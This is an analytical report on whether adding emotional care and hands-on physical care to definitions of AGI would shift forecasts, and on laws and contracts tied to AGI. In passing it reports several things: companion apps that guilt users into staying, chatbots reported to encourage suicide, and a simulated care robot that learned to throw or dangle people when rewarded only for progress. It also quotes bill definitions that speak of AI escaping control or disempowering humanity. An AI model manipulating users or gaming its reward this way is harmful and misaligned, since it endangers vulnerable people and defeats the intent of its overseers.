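The evidence for chatbots as companions is weaker than the evidence for them as therapists. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-term students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, while others talked to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by someone else.

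Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users for longer, surveying 1,182 people who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The links were small. One standard deviation more use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.

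These results can't show that the chatbots caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time spent with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people with few friends may have turned to chatbots more. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

Evidence of dependence is also mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the same paper cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to say goodbye. These apps kept people talking longer by making them feel guilty or afraid of missing something. A trial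 average can also hide harm to a few people, and Festor and colleagues point to reports of chatbots encouraging suicide.

The companion apps' farewells show why the length of a relationship alone is a poor measure of care. A company can keep a user for a year by helping her or by making it hard for her to leave. Researchers would have to look at the rest of her life, including her friendships, to tell the difference.

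### Is care a performance or a relationship?

Suppose a widow writes to a kind correspondent every evening for a year. She sleeps better and starts seeing her friends again. Then she learns that the correspondent was a program. People who think of care as a performance, judged by how the person fares, would say she received care and still has its benefits. Those who think care is a relationship with someone who is concerned about her would say she was wrong to believe she had it.

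Wenger and colleagues set out the case for the first view, that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted and understood. AI can make people feel this way at any hour without getting tired. Human carers are often distracted or merely polite, and their patients may still benefit. A supporter of this view can still condemn the manipulative apps, because their users may fare badly in the long run.

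In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) gives one argument for the second view. Empathy takes effort, so a person who offers it shows that the recipient matters to them, whereas a chatbot's reply takes it no effort. Wenger and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. This undermines the claim that people can sense the missing effort, but it doesn't refute Perry's argument, which is about actual rather than perceived effort.

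Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another, adds detail to the second view. Nel Noddings wrote that a carer attends closely to another person and is moved to act for that person's sake. She considered caring complete only when the other person recognises it. Therabot's users seem to have responded to it much as they would to a carer, but Noddings also requires something of the carer's motives, which users' ratings can't measure. Virginia Held regarded care as both work and a value, so in her view caring tasks done without concern would lack something important.

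Joan Tronto's account of care is easier to apply to machines. It requires attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness to how the person receives the care. Researchers could test a chatbot for three of these, but responsibility requires someone to be accountable for what happens. In the Therabot trial, the staff were accountable. An app with no staff behind it would fail Tronto's standard, however good its replies were.

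Alison Gopnik adds in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023) that care usually grows out of close personal relationships, and so fits poorly with moral theories based on total welfare, universal duties or contracts. Parents don't decide by calculation to look after their own child. A chatbot that treats millions of users alike seems to lack this attachment to one person. But the *Introduction* to a collection on caregiving that Gopnik co-edited stresses that human care extends well beyond one's own offspring. Nurses care for strangers and move between wards, so a close personal bond can't be essential to all care.

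Requiring vulnerability raises a similar difficulty. A friend who comforts someone can be hurt or rejected, and a chatbot apparently can't. But a therapist who keeps a professional distance also risks little with each client, and few people would deny that she cares for them. Real concern is therefore the strongest part of the second view. Wenger and colleagues assume that AI has no feelings and so cannot have such concern, but their experiments don't test this.

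A compromise would define concern by what a system reliably does when a person's interests conflict with its developer's. A companion that encouraged a lonely user to ring her brother, even though she would then use the app less, would meet this definition. Brian Christian's essay on machine caregiving, summarised in CHAI's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), traces a related change in AI research, from simple rewards towards relationships that resemble care. Concern defined by behaviour can be tested, but a follower of Noddings would reply that a system that passes is only better at performing care.

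### What an emotional requirement does to the date

| What the definition demands | What would settle it | Effect on a cognitive AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Beat ordinary people on standard emotional intelligence tests | The tests in Schlegel's study | None, since models had done so by January 2025 |
| Write replies that people rate as highly as a stranger's | Blind ratings | None, for short written replies |
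| Notice concealed feelings as well as a skilled adult does | Harder tests with a human comparison | Probably little or none |
| Leave users better off after a year than human support would | A randomised trial lasting a year | At least the length of the trial, if proof is required |
| Have someone answer for the care | Laws, contracts and staffing | Depends on institutions, not on AI's ability |
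| Feel real concern | No agreed test | Impossible to date |

On the performance view, AI may already meet an emotional requirement or nearly meet it, so adding one to a cognitive definition of AGI would delay the estimated date little or not at all.

The year-long trial is the exception, because it can't begin until the system exists. A system that arrives in 2028 could not pass before 2029, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it. Researchers would have to decide whether the result also applied to the new model.

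If the definition requires real concern, forecasters can still give probabilities, but progress in AI need not change them. One forecaster might think there is only a 20% chance that any machine will ever feel concern. Her probability of AGI by any date is then at most 20%, so she has no median date. Another might be 90% sure that machines will feel concern by 2030. Both could watch the same chatbot comfort people for decades without either being proved wrong. A survey that averaged their answers would mostly measure their views about machine minds.

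## Hands-on care of children, patients and old people

Hands-on care is bodily help such as feeding, washing, dressing, lifting or changing a person. It requires many of the same skills as housework, but the robot has to handle someone who can feel pain, move unexpectedly or change their mind. Shigeki Sugano, the roboticist behind the Japanese care robot AIREC, said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan’s elderly* (2025) that engineers worldwide were developing humanoids, but that these robots rarely came into direct contact with people.

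### From bed to chair, step by step

Moving a frail person from a bed to a chair involves most of the difficulties of hands-on care. The carer first explains what she is about to do and checks that the person agrees. She then watches for signs of pain throughout the move.

Some robots can adjust the physical help they give in response to speech. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 18 older adults spoke to a robot arm to change its path, speed and pressure during three kinds of physical help, such as scratching an itch. "Go slower" halves the speed, and no single request can change it by more than a factor of three. But if someone says only "This doesn't feel good", the robot asks what they mean and continues its planned movement until they explain, whereas a nurse would ease off before asking. The method also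 requires speech, so it can't serve infants or the many people with advanced dementia who can no longer speak.

To lift someone, a carer slides her arms under the person's back and thighs. She has to hold firmly enough that the person doesn't slip, but not so hard that she bruises them. Cameras would not help a robot much with this, because bedding and the robot's own arms hide the points of contact. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, when they taught a robot to pull a sleeve onto someone's arm. A slight bend of the elbow can snag the cloth without showing on camera, so they trained the robot to use force readings as well.

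During the lift, the carer has to support a many-jointed body that may jerk or go limp. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained the robot AIREC by trial and error in a simulator to carry a person to a wheelchair. When they rewarded it mainly for getting the person closer to the chair, it learned to throw the person or carry them upside down by the ankles. They fixed this by also rewarding it for keeping its arms close to chosen parts of the person's body and for following a rough path. To imitate spasms, they pushed the simulated person's chest at random moments with a force equal to the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms. The robot then learned a tighter hold, with one hand over the person's shoulder. This hold makes a fall less likely but could injure someone with brittle bones.

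The most dangerous moment in lifting a person comes if they start to slip. Falling from the height of a bed takes about a third of a second. A good carer feels the slip begin and tightens her grip, or lowers the person gently to the floor. Robots usually rely on an emergency stop. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a robot that stops moving if it receives no all-clear signal from its safety program for half a second. That is fine for feeding, where the worst result is usually a delayed mouthful. During a lift, half a second is too long, and a robot that stopped halfway would leave the person hanging in its arms.

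An infant is light enough for most robots to lift, but changing one is still hard because the baby wriggles, can't say what hurts, and may roll off the table as soon as the robot lets go.

### Errors per year

A robot that folds 95% of T-shirts correctly is useful, because its owner can refold the rest. Transfers are different. Suppose a person needs six a day, or 2,190 a year. Then

failed transfers per year = 2,190 × (1 − success rate)

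| Success rate | Failures for one person | Failures in a home with 20 such residents |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 110 a year | 2,190 a year |
| 99% | 22 a year | 438 a year |
| 99.9% | 2 a year | 44 a year |
| 99.99% | 1 every 4 or 5 years | 4 a year |
| 99.999% | 1 every 46 years | 1 every 2 years or so |

AGIBOT's robots reached 99.99% in a factory, but only after a month of preparation for those particular tasks. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) makes a similar calculation for single movements. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100 mistakes a day. Those mistakes could cost money in a factory, but in a hospital they could kill someone.

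Not every failure is an accident, since a robot may notice the problem before it lifts and call for help. A better formula is

accidents per year = transfers × chance that something goes wrong × chance that the robot fails to recover

If something goes wrong in 1% of transfers but the robot recovers safely from 99% of those failures, the person has one accident every four or five years. A robot that could not recover would need a 99.99% success rate to have the same accident rate. Human carers also drop people, and often injure their own backs, so demanding that a robot never fail would be unfair. A definition of AGI that requires a robot to match a competent carer should specify the carer's accident rate.

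### What robots have done

In November 2026, Miller and colleagues reported that the humanoid robot AIREC had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help during the transfer. As far as they know, no humanoid had done this before. In February 2025, the same robot rolled a man onto his side in a laboratory, a movement carers use to change nappies and prevent bedsores, according to Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025).

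The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, about as much as a three-year-old. AIREC can't lift more than about 35 kg, and it would need shoulder motors about 70% stronger to hold a 50 kg adult. Stronger motors exist, and *CART-MPC* (2025), a paper on robots that work with lifting equipment, lists earlier care robots with payloads of up to 80 kg. But the Japanese robots that lifted real people between 2006 and 2015 still needed a caregiver to do key parts of the job, such as lifting the legs. Engineers have therefore built robots that are strong enough and robots that work independently, but not yet one that does both.

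AIREC also made the transfer by replaying movements from the simulator without adjusting them in response to the mannequin, and the same sequence sometimes failed. In the simulator, the software could cope with spasms and bodies of different sizes, but this has not yet been demonstrated on the real robot.

Research on robotic feeding, dressing and washing has involved real people, though not many. Nanavati and colleagues tested their feeding robot in offices and a cafeteria, then in one man's home. *RAF-HI* describes a similar robot in a hospital's spinal cord injury ward. Hao and colleagues tested dressing, and *PrioriTouch* (2025) tested washing in bed, using ground coffee as dirt.

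| Task | Who took part | Result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, outside the lab | 6 people who need help to eat | All ate a meal, and the robot picked up about 80% of main-dish bites | Cut up the food, chose each bite, corrected the robot |
| Feeding, at home | 1 man, 10 meals in 5 days | He ate every meal with the robot | The same, and adjusted it for dim light or working in bed |
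| Feeding, in hospital | 2 inpatients, 8 meals | 77% of attempts to pick up food ended in a bite | Chose the food by voice, and stepped in 36 times |
| Dressing | 12 adults aged 21 to 39, 168 trials | The sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average | Put the garment in the robot's grip and the arm within reach |
| Washing an arm and a leg | 8 people with no visible mobility limitations | 7 preferred the new control method to an older one | Kept still and said when contact was uncomfortable |
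| Lifting | A 15 kg mannequin | Succeeded, but not every time | Set up the room, then nothing during the transfer |

Feeding is the care task closest to everyday use for robots. Obi and Neater Eater, two feeding robots simpler than the University of Washington's, are already on sale for $8,625 and $6,500. The university's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports that users in another study said picking up about 80% of bites was good enough. They can accept that many misses because each one delays the meal by only a few seconds. A fork that pushes too hard could hurt them, so the university's robot stops if the force exceeds one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, as it approaches the face.

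The man who helped design this robot cared more about controlling it than about having it act autonomously. If a robot fed him, he said, "it would be me feeding me". Under a definition of AGI that requires care without any human input, the robot's reliance on his choices would be a shortcoming, even though he wanted the robot because it let him make them.

A good success rate doesn't guarantee a useful robot either. The two hospital patients gave their robot a usability score of 47.5 out of 100, an F on the usual grading scale, although it did about as well technically as the best earlier systems.

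The dressing and washing results are weaker evidence about care for frail people. Hao's volunteers were young and imitated tremors and other awkward movements. Putting on one sleeve took up to 80 seconds, and a trial ended if the force went above 18 newtons. The robot also couldn't pick up an arm that was hanging down. *Manip4Care* (2025), a paper on robots that move people's limbs, may help to solve this problem. In the washing study, participants lay still while a robot wiped two limbs, which is a small part of bathing someone.

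### Robots in care homes

The best evidence on how care robots affect staff comes from Japan. Researchers at Stanford, Tokyo and Notre Dame found that robots helped Japanese nursing homes keep their workers and led them to employ more people, according to Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026). But these robots mostly help carers rather than replace them. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account of the research from Stanford's Asia-Pacific centre (APARC), describes wearable and free-standing devices that take some of the strain when staff lift residents from bed to wheelchair. The carer still decides how to hold the person and notices if something hurts.

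Understaffed homes might hire everyone they could find whether or not robots could do the work alone, so the employment figures are weak evidence of what robots can do without staff. The results may not apply to China or Europe, where wages, subsidies and staffing rules differ.

Some of the most practical care devices don't touch anyone. Sensors under the mattress show staff whether residents are asleep, so fewer people have to do rounds at night. *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* found that ward rounds took 37% of nursing hours in a survey of medical and surgical wards, and suggests that robots could take over much of this work. If that estimate is right, robots could save nurses a lot of time by observing patients, long before they can physically handle them.

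The same distinction comes up in interviews for *The expected benefits of using social robots*. A care worker hoped that a robot would tell residents when their catheters were due for changing, because the residents kept asking. But she said she couldn't hand over the job entirely, because "you ultimately have to do it yourself". Care workers also need time to learn to use robots. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* describes a training programme of ten 90-minute lessons for Japanese care workers.

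A robot could avoid lifting people by using a hoist, as many carers do. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes a humanoid that pushes a patient-lifting device into place while a person controls parts of the job remotely. *CART-MPC* deals with a more delicate part, tying the straps. Hoists would make strength less important, but somebody would still have to get the sling under the patient.

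### What experts expected in 2020 and 2021

The most detailed forecast of care work predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much AI could reduce the time people spend on 17 household tasks within five and ten years. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021. After seeing one another's answers and reasons, 57 of them changed at least one estimate.

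| Task | Share of time automatable in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Washing dishes | 33% | 47% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
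| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Escorting a child outside the home | 14% | 24% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average | 27% | 39% |

The ten-year average was 44% of the time spent on housework and 28% of the time spent on care. These percentages aren't probabilities, so they don't give a date by which a robot could look after a child on its own.

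British experts expected more automation within ten years than Japanese experts did (42% against 36%). British men were the most optimistic (46%), followed by British and Japanese women (both about 38%) and Japanese men (35%). Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men saw little demand for such machines because their wives did most of the housework. By profession, people in business averaged 42%, academics 40%, and those in corporate research and start-ups 35%, perhaps because this last group knew the practical obstacles best. Individual estimates ranged from 9% to 72%. The panel was small and not a random sample, so the group differences are only suggestive.

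The experts were told to consider only what was technically possible, but many didn't. Most of their reasons for low care estimates were social, such as privacy and the effect on a child's development. One called automated care "the very last thing society will ever accept". The gap between their housework and care estimates therefore probably overstates how much harder they thought care was for a machine.

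The experts' five-year forecasts can now be checked. They expected 12% of physical childcare and 27% of teaching a child to be automatable by some time between September 2025 and June 2026. None of the robot studies in the earlier table involved a child, so the 12% looks too high unless devices such as smart baby monitors count under the experts' very broad definition of automation. The 27% looks too low, since a chatbot can now explain most school subjects. Once again, the experts underestimated progress on mental tasks more than on physical ones.

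### Forecasts for nappies, childcare and old age

Forecasters on Metaculus estimate when the public will be able to buy a robot that can change a baby's nappy reliably, safely and without help. In December 2024, the median of 17 forecasters was June 2040, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2033 to 2060. By late 2025, the median of 18 forecasters was July 2041. The date moved about a year later while forecasts for general AI were moving earlier, but with so few forecasters, one or two people could have caused the shift.

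In mid-2025, traders on Manifold's *Robot Childcare by end of 2030?* gave an 8% chance that California and the United States would approve a childcare robot costing less than $100,000. The robot needs only five of eight abilities, so it could qualify by supervising, entertaining and feeding a child, managing bedtime and messaging the parents, without being able to change a nappy. Legal approval may be the bigger obstacle. One trader complained that the question was more about politics than about what robots could do.

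In 2018, Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would physically help old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In mid-2026 he said the prediction was safe because nobody had shown a robot doing even one of these tasks "again and again". He now thinks such robots are "much, much further away" than 2028, and regrets that governments and companies haven't funded the basic research. AIREC's transfer a few months later didn't meet his standard, since it sometimes failed and the patient was a mannequin. Feeding robots have a better record, but Brooks didn't include feeding in his examples.

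He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people until after 2036 unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. AIREC avoids part of this problem because it moves on a rolling base, though it can still tip over.

More optimistic forecasts often leave out hands-on care. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, recently said that robots would be part of daily life in five to ten years. Rachman and colleagues, who quote him, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds, carry laundry and hand residents their coffee, while human staff help residents enjoy their meals and finally have time to chat.

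### Certification and liability

A robot that can care for people safely may still have to wait years for permission to do so. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, first appeared in 2014. ISO/TS 15066, which covers industrial robots that work beside people, limits how hard they may press on each part of the body. These limits are based largely on when contact starts to hurt healthy adults, and much lower forces could harm a newborn or a very frail person.

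Nanavati's feeding robot stays far below such limits, since most of its movements stop when the force reaches four newtons. A robot can't lift a person with so little force, because a 50 kg person presses down on whatever is holding them with almost 500 newtons, however gentle the robot is. The safety of a lift depends on where the force falls and how widely the robot spreads it, which a single force limit can't account for.

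Learned software is also hard to certify. Miller and colleagues point out that a typical neural network comes with no guarantee against unsafe actions when the situation changes slightly. Much of the evidence for its safety therefore has to come from testing. If a robot has completed n transfers without an accident, a tester can be 95% confident that

accident rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

Suppose the target is no more than one accident in ten years for a person who needs six transfers a day, or about one accident per 22,000 transfers. To show that a robot meets this target, testers would need about 66,000 transfers in a row without an accident. One robot making six transfers a day would take 30 years, but 100 robots could do it in under four months. Testers would have to start with mannequins and healthy volunteers, and repeat at least some of the tests whenever the software changed.

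Liability also delays the use of care robots. If a robot drops someone, the family may blame the manufacturer, the software supplier or the care home. Insurers who can't yet estimate the accident rate may charge a lot or refuse cover. Like certification, liability affects when people can use the robot, not what it can do, so it delays AGI only if the definition requires the robot to be on sale or in use. The testing matters under any definition, because without it nobody would know whether the robot was capable.

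### How many years a care requirement might add

In the most direct comparison, forecasters on the two Metaculus questions expect the nappy-changing robot nine years after a general household robot. Part of that gap has nothing to do with care, because the household robot only has to be developed, while the nappy-changer must be on sale. Brooks expects a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can find its way around almost any American home no earlier than 2026, and an expensive product no earlier than 2030, which suggests that going from development to sale might take about four years. Subtracting those four years leaves about five that may reflect the added difficulty of care.

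A reasonable guess, therefore, is that adding hands-on care to a definition of AGI that already includes general household skills would delay AGI's arrival by five years. This guess is based on pre-2026 forecasts from at most 71 people and on one roboticist's view of a different machine. The true delay could easily be anywhere from zero to more than ten years.

Requiring hands-on care would add almost no delay if the definition already required a robot to do every other physical job safely among people. Such a robot would need good touch, quick reactions and a sure grip, and might need little more to lift a patient. The delay would be longer if those abilities had to wait for new sensors, or if proving safety took years of trials.

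The timeline also depends on which care tasks a definition includes. Requiring only help with eating might add no time, because feeding robots may be good enough before any robot can run a household. A definition that covered every kind of bodily care would not be met until robots could do the last task they master, which could be lifting, bathing or helping someone in pain to use the toilet.

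## Laws, contracts and company pledges that depend on the definition

Adding robots or nursing to a definition of AGI has direct legal or financial consequences only if a law, contract or promise takes effect when AGI arrives, and few do. Some legal texts refer instead to the computing power used to train a model, and others to what the model can do. The best-known contract that depended on the word AGI, between OpenAI and Microsoft, stopped doing so in April 2026.

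### Rules based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which covers any model with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, even if all of them are mental. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also apply these rules to a model trained with less computation for other reasons, such as how many people use it.

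Neither test involves physical work or care, so adding them to the definition of AGI would not change when these duties apply. Calling a model AGI doesn't start an approval process either. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe has no check before release, and that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and is not advance clearance.

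Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers who exceed it would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

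Lawmakers like computing power because developers can count it before they know what a model will be able to do. For language models, a common approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

This measure is a poor guide to physical skill. The robot model π0.7, for example, starts from the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Google trained that version on about four trillion pieces of text, which works out to roughly 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the one in the Senate bill. Training on robot data adds to the total, but reaching even the European threshold would take about a hundred times as much computing as the original training. A robot could therefore become good enough to work in strangers' homes without its model crossing either threshold, although ordinary product-safety law would still apply.

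A fixed computing threshold also becomes a worse measure of ability as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it.

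### Bills that describe a superintelligence

The same Senate bill defines artificial superintelligence, though only as something for the programme to study. A system qualifies if it can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds people's cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", and could change itself in ways that escape human control. Software alone can meet all three criteria. The programme would help Congress judge how likely such a system is, and would draw up options for dealing with it, including nationalisation.

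Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

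Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill's first condition as exceeding human cognitive ability. A system that merely equals people would be legal under that description but illegal under the sponsors' own summary. "A broad range" is also a lower threshold than the "most cognitive tasks" that Morris and colleagues require for Competent AGI, and much lower than full marks in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*. A system could therefore meet the bill's definition of superintelligence before it meets either definition of AGI. The ban might even cover Astra if a court accepted what Brockman and Huang said in September.

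Such a law would give companies a reason to prefer a demanding definition. A firm that advertises AGI today could later argue in court that its model isn't generally intelligent because it can't cook or change a nappy. That argument would fail because the bill specifies "cognitive". The second condition probably doesn't require a robot either, since a system could act through computer networks or through people it pays or deceives.

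Adding a physical requirement would affect the two bills differently because they combine their conditions differently. Suppose a system will meet all of the existing conditions in 2028, and robots will be able to do most physical work in 2035. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition requires all three of its characteristics, so adding physical work as a fourth would move its date to 2035. The Sanders–Casar definition requires only one of its two conditions, so adding physical work as a third alternative would leave its date at 2028. If robots reached that level before 2028, the date would be earlier. Adding physical work as a requirement within both existing conditions would delay the ban to 2035.

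The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, whether or not anyone had built AGI by then.

The earlier campaign for a prohibition also used a cognitive definition. In October 2025, a public statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) for a moratorium on new AI data centres quotes the call by the statement's signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The statement calls for action before such a system exists,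 so adding a physical requirement to the definition would not delay the prohibition. A regulator enforcing it would have to predict which training runs might produce a superintelligence, and would probably rely on computing power or tests of earlier models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called on the AI industry to slow development without waiting for AGI. In a September 2026 essay, he warned that the current pace could end in catastrophe. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he also asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety between AI companies. Because he is responding to the current pace of development and not the arrival of AGI, adding a physical or care requirement to the definition of AGI would not postpone the slowdown he proposes.

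### A defence law that leaves AGI undefined

In July 2025, U.S. Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Department of Defense. The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", a definition that includes neither physical work nor hands-on care.

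Congress created a similar body in December 2025, in the annual defence act, but called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and left the definition out. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) still requires the committee to form a policy on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to study whether adversaries are pursuing it. But its deadlines are all fixed calendar dates. The Secretary of Defense had to set it up by 1 April 2026, it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

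The definition can therefore change what the committee writes but not when it has to act. The law lists technologies that could lead to AGI, including frontier models, world models (which predict how surroundings will change), brain-like computing and new chip designs. The list omits robots, but the committee can add to it. If its members use a cognitive definition, they may report that AGI is close and say little about robots. They could predict a date many years later if they define AGI as a machine that could replace a soldier or a medic. Without an agreed definition, readers in Congress may not realize which kind of forecast they have received.

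### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a pledge that does depend on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be settled case by case, but OpenAI would typically act once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years. In the notation of a timeline estimate, that is

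P(the rival builds AGI within two years) > 50%

A physical requirement could postpone the point at which OpenAI should stop competing by years. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building cognitive AGI by the end of 2028, but only a 15% chance of building a system that can also do physical work by then. OpenAI should stop competing at the end of 2026 under a cognitive-only definition, but could continue under the broader one. The charter's own definition refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear whether AGI must be able to do physical work.

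The pledge refers to a particular project, so even forecasts that already look high enough, such as Shane Legg's 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, may not trigger it. Legg's forecast covers all developers. If three companies were equally likely to get there first, each would have a chance of only about 22%. OpenAI would also have to agree that the leading rival was safety-conscious, and that judgment doesn't depend on whether the definition of AGI includes physical tasks.

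The pledge's current legal force is unclear. OpenAI still publishes the charter, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, agreed in October 2025 alongside its restructuring, requires its for-profit arm to keep doing so. The memorandum describes the charter as the principles that arm "will use to execute the Mission". A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. The duty to publish is clear, but a duty to carry out the pledge would be much harder to enforce, because the charter leaves the specifics to later agreements and states only what the trigger "might be".

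Altman's April 2026 principles do not repeat the pledge and say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, so that conclusion goes slightly too far, but a company that intended to keep such an unusual promise would probably have mentioned it.

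In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The companies went on competing, so this did not fulfil the pledge. Fulfilling it could be legally risky, because competition authorities are suspicious of rivals who agree to stop competing, whatever their reason.

Another part of the California agreement offers more protection and does not depend on the definition of AGI. The safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee could use this power against a dangerous but narrow model without deciding whether it was generally intelligent.

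### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on AGI not having arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording through each revision.

| Date | What depended on AGI | How the companies would decide | Effect of requiring physical work |
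|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI planned to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft | No test announced, though the charter had a definition | A delay, if the charter covers manual work |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Microsoft's commercial rights | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | None, unless the profits had to come from robots |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies it | A delay, but only until 2030 for research methods |
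| February 2026 | The same | The same | The same |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Fixed dates | None |

According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, the profit test would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors were entitled to. This replaced a vague question about ability with one about money, which is an odd measure of intelligence. A chatbot could pass by selling enough advertising, without doing any physical work. A highly capable robot nurse would contribute nothing if OpenAI sold it at cost. A price war could also delay the date when AGI counts as achieved, by reducing profits without making any system less capable.

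The test was also ambiguous, despite its specific figure of $100 billion. It required the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued that a convincing projection was enough, while Microsoft might have argued that the profits had to be earned first. OpenAI had an interest in the test being met early, since that would free it from Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft had an interest in delay. If the test had been based on work rather than profit, Microsoft would have gained from every manual job that the definition included.

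The independent panel, introduced in October 2025, meant that OpenAI could no longer decide alone. The companies did not publish the definition the panel was to use. In February 2026 they said that both the contractual definition and the process remained the same. The revised contract also limited how much the definition could matter. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first:

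end of research rights = min(year the panel verifies AGI, 2030)

If a physical requirement had moved AGI from 2028 to 2035, Microsoft would have kept those rights for only two more years, because they were due to end by 2030. The announcement gave no fixed end date for its exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models, so a panel with a demanding standard for AGI could have extended them for much longer.

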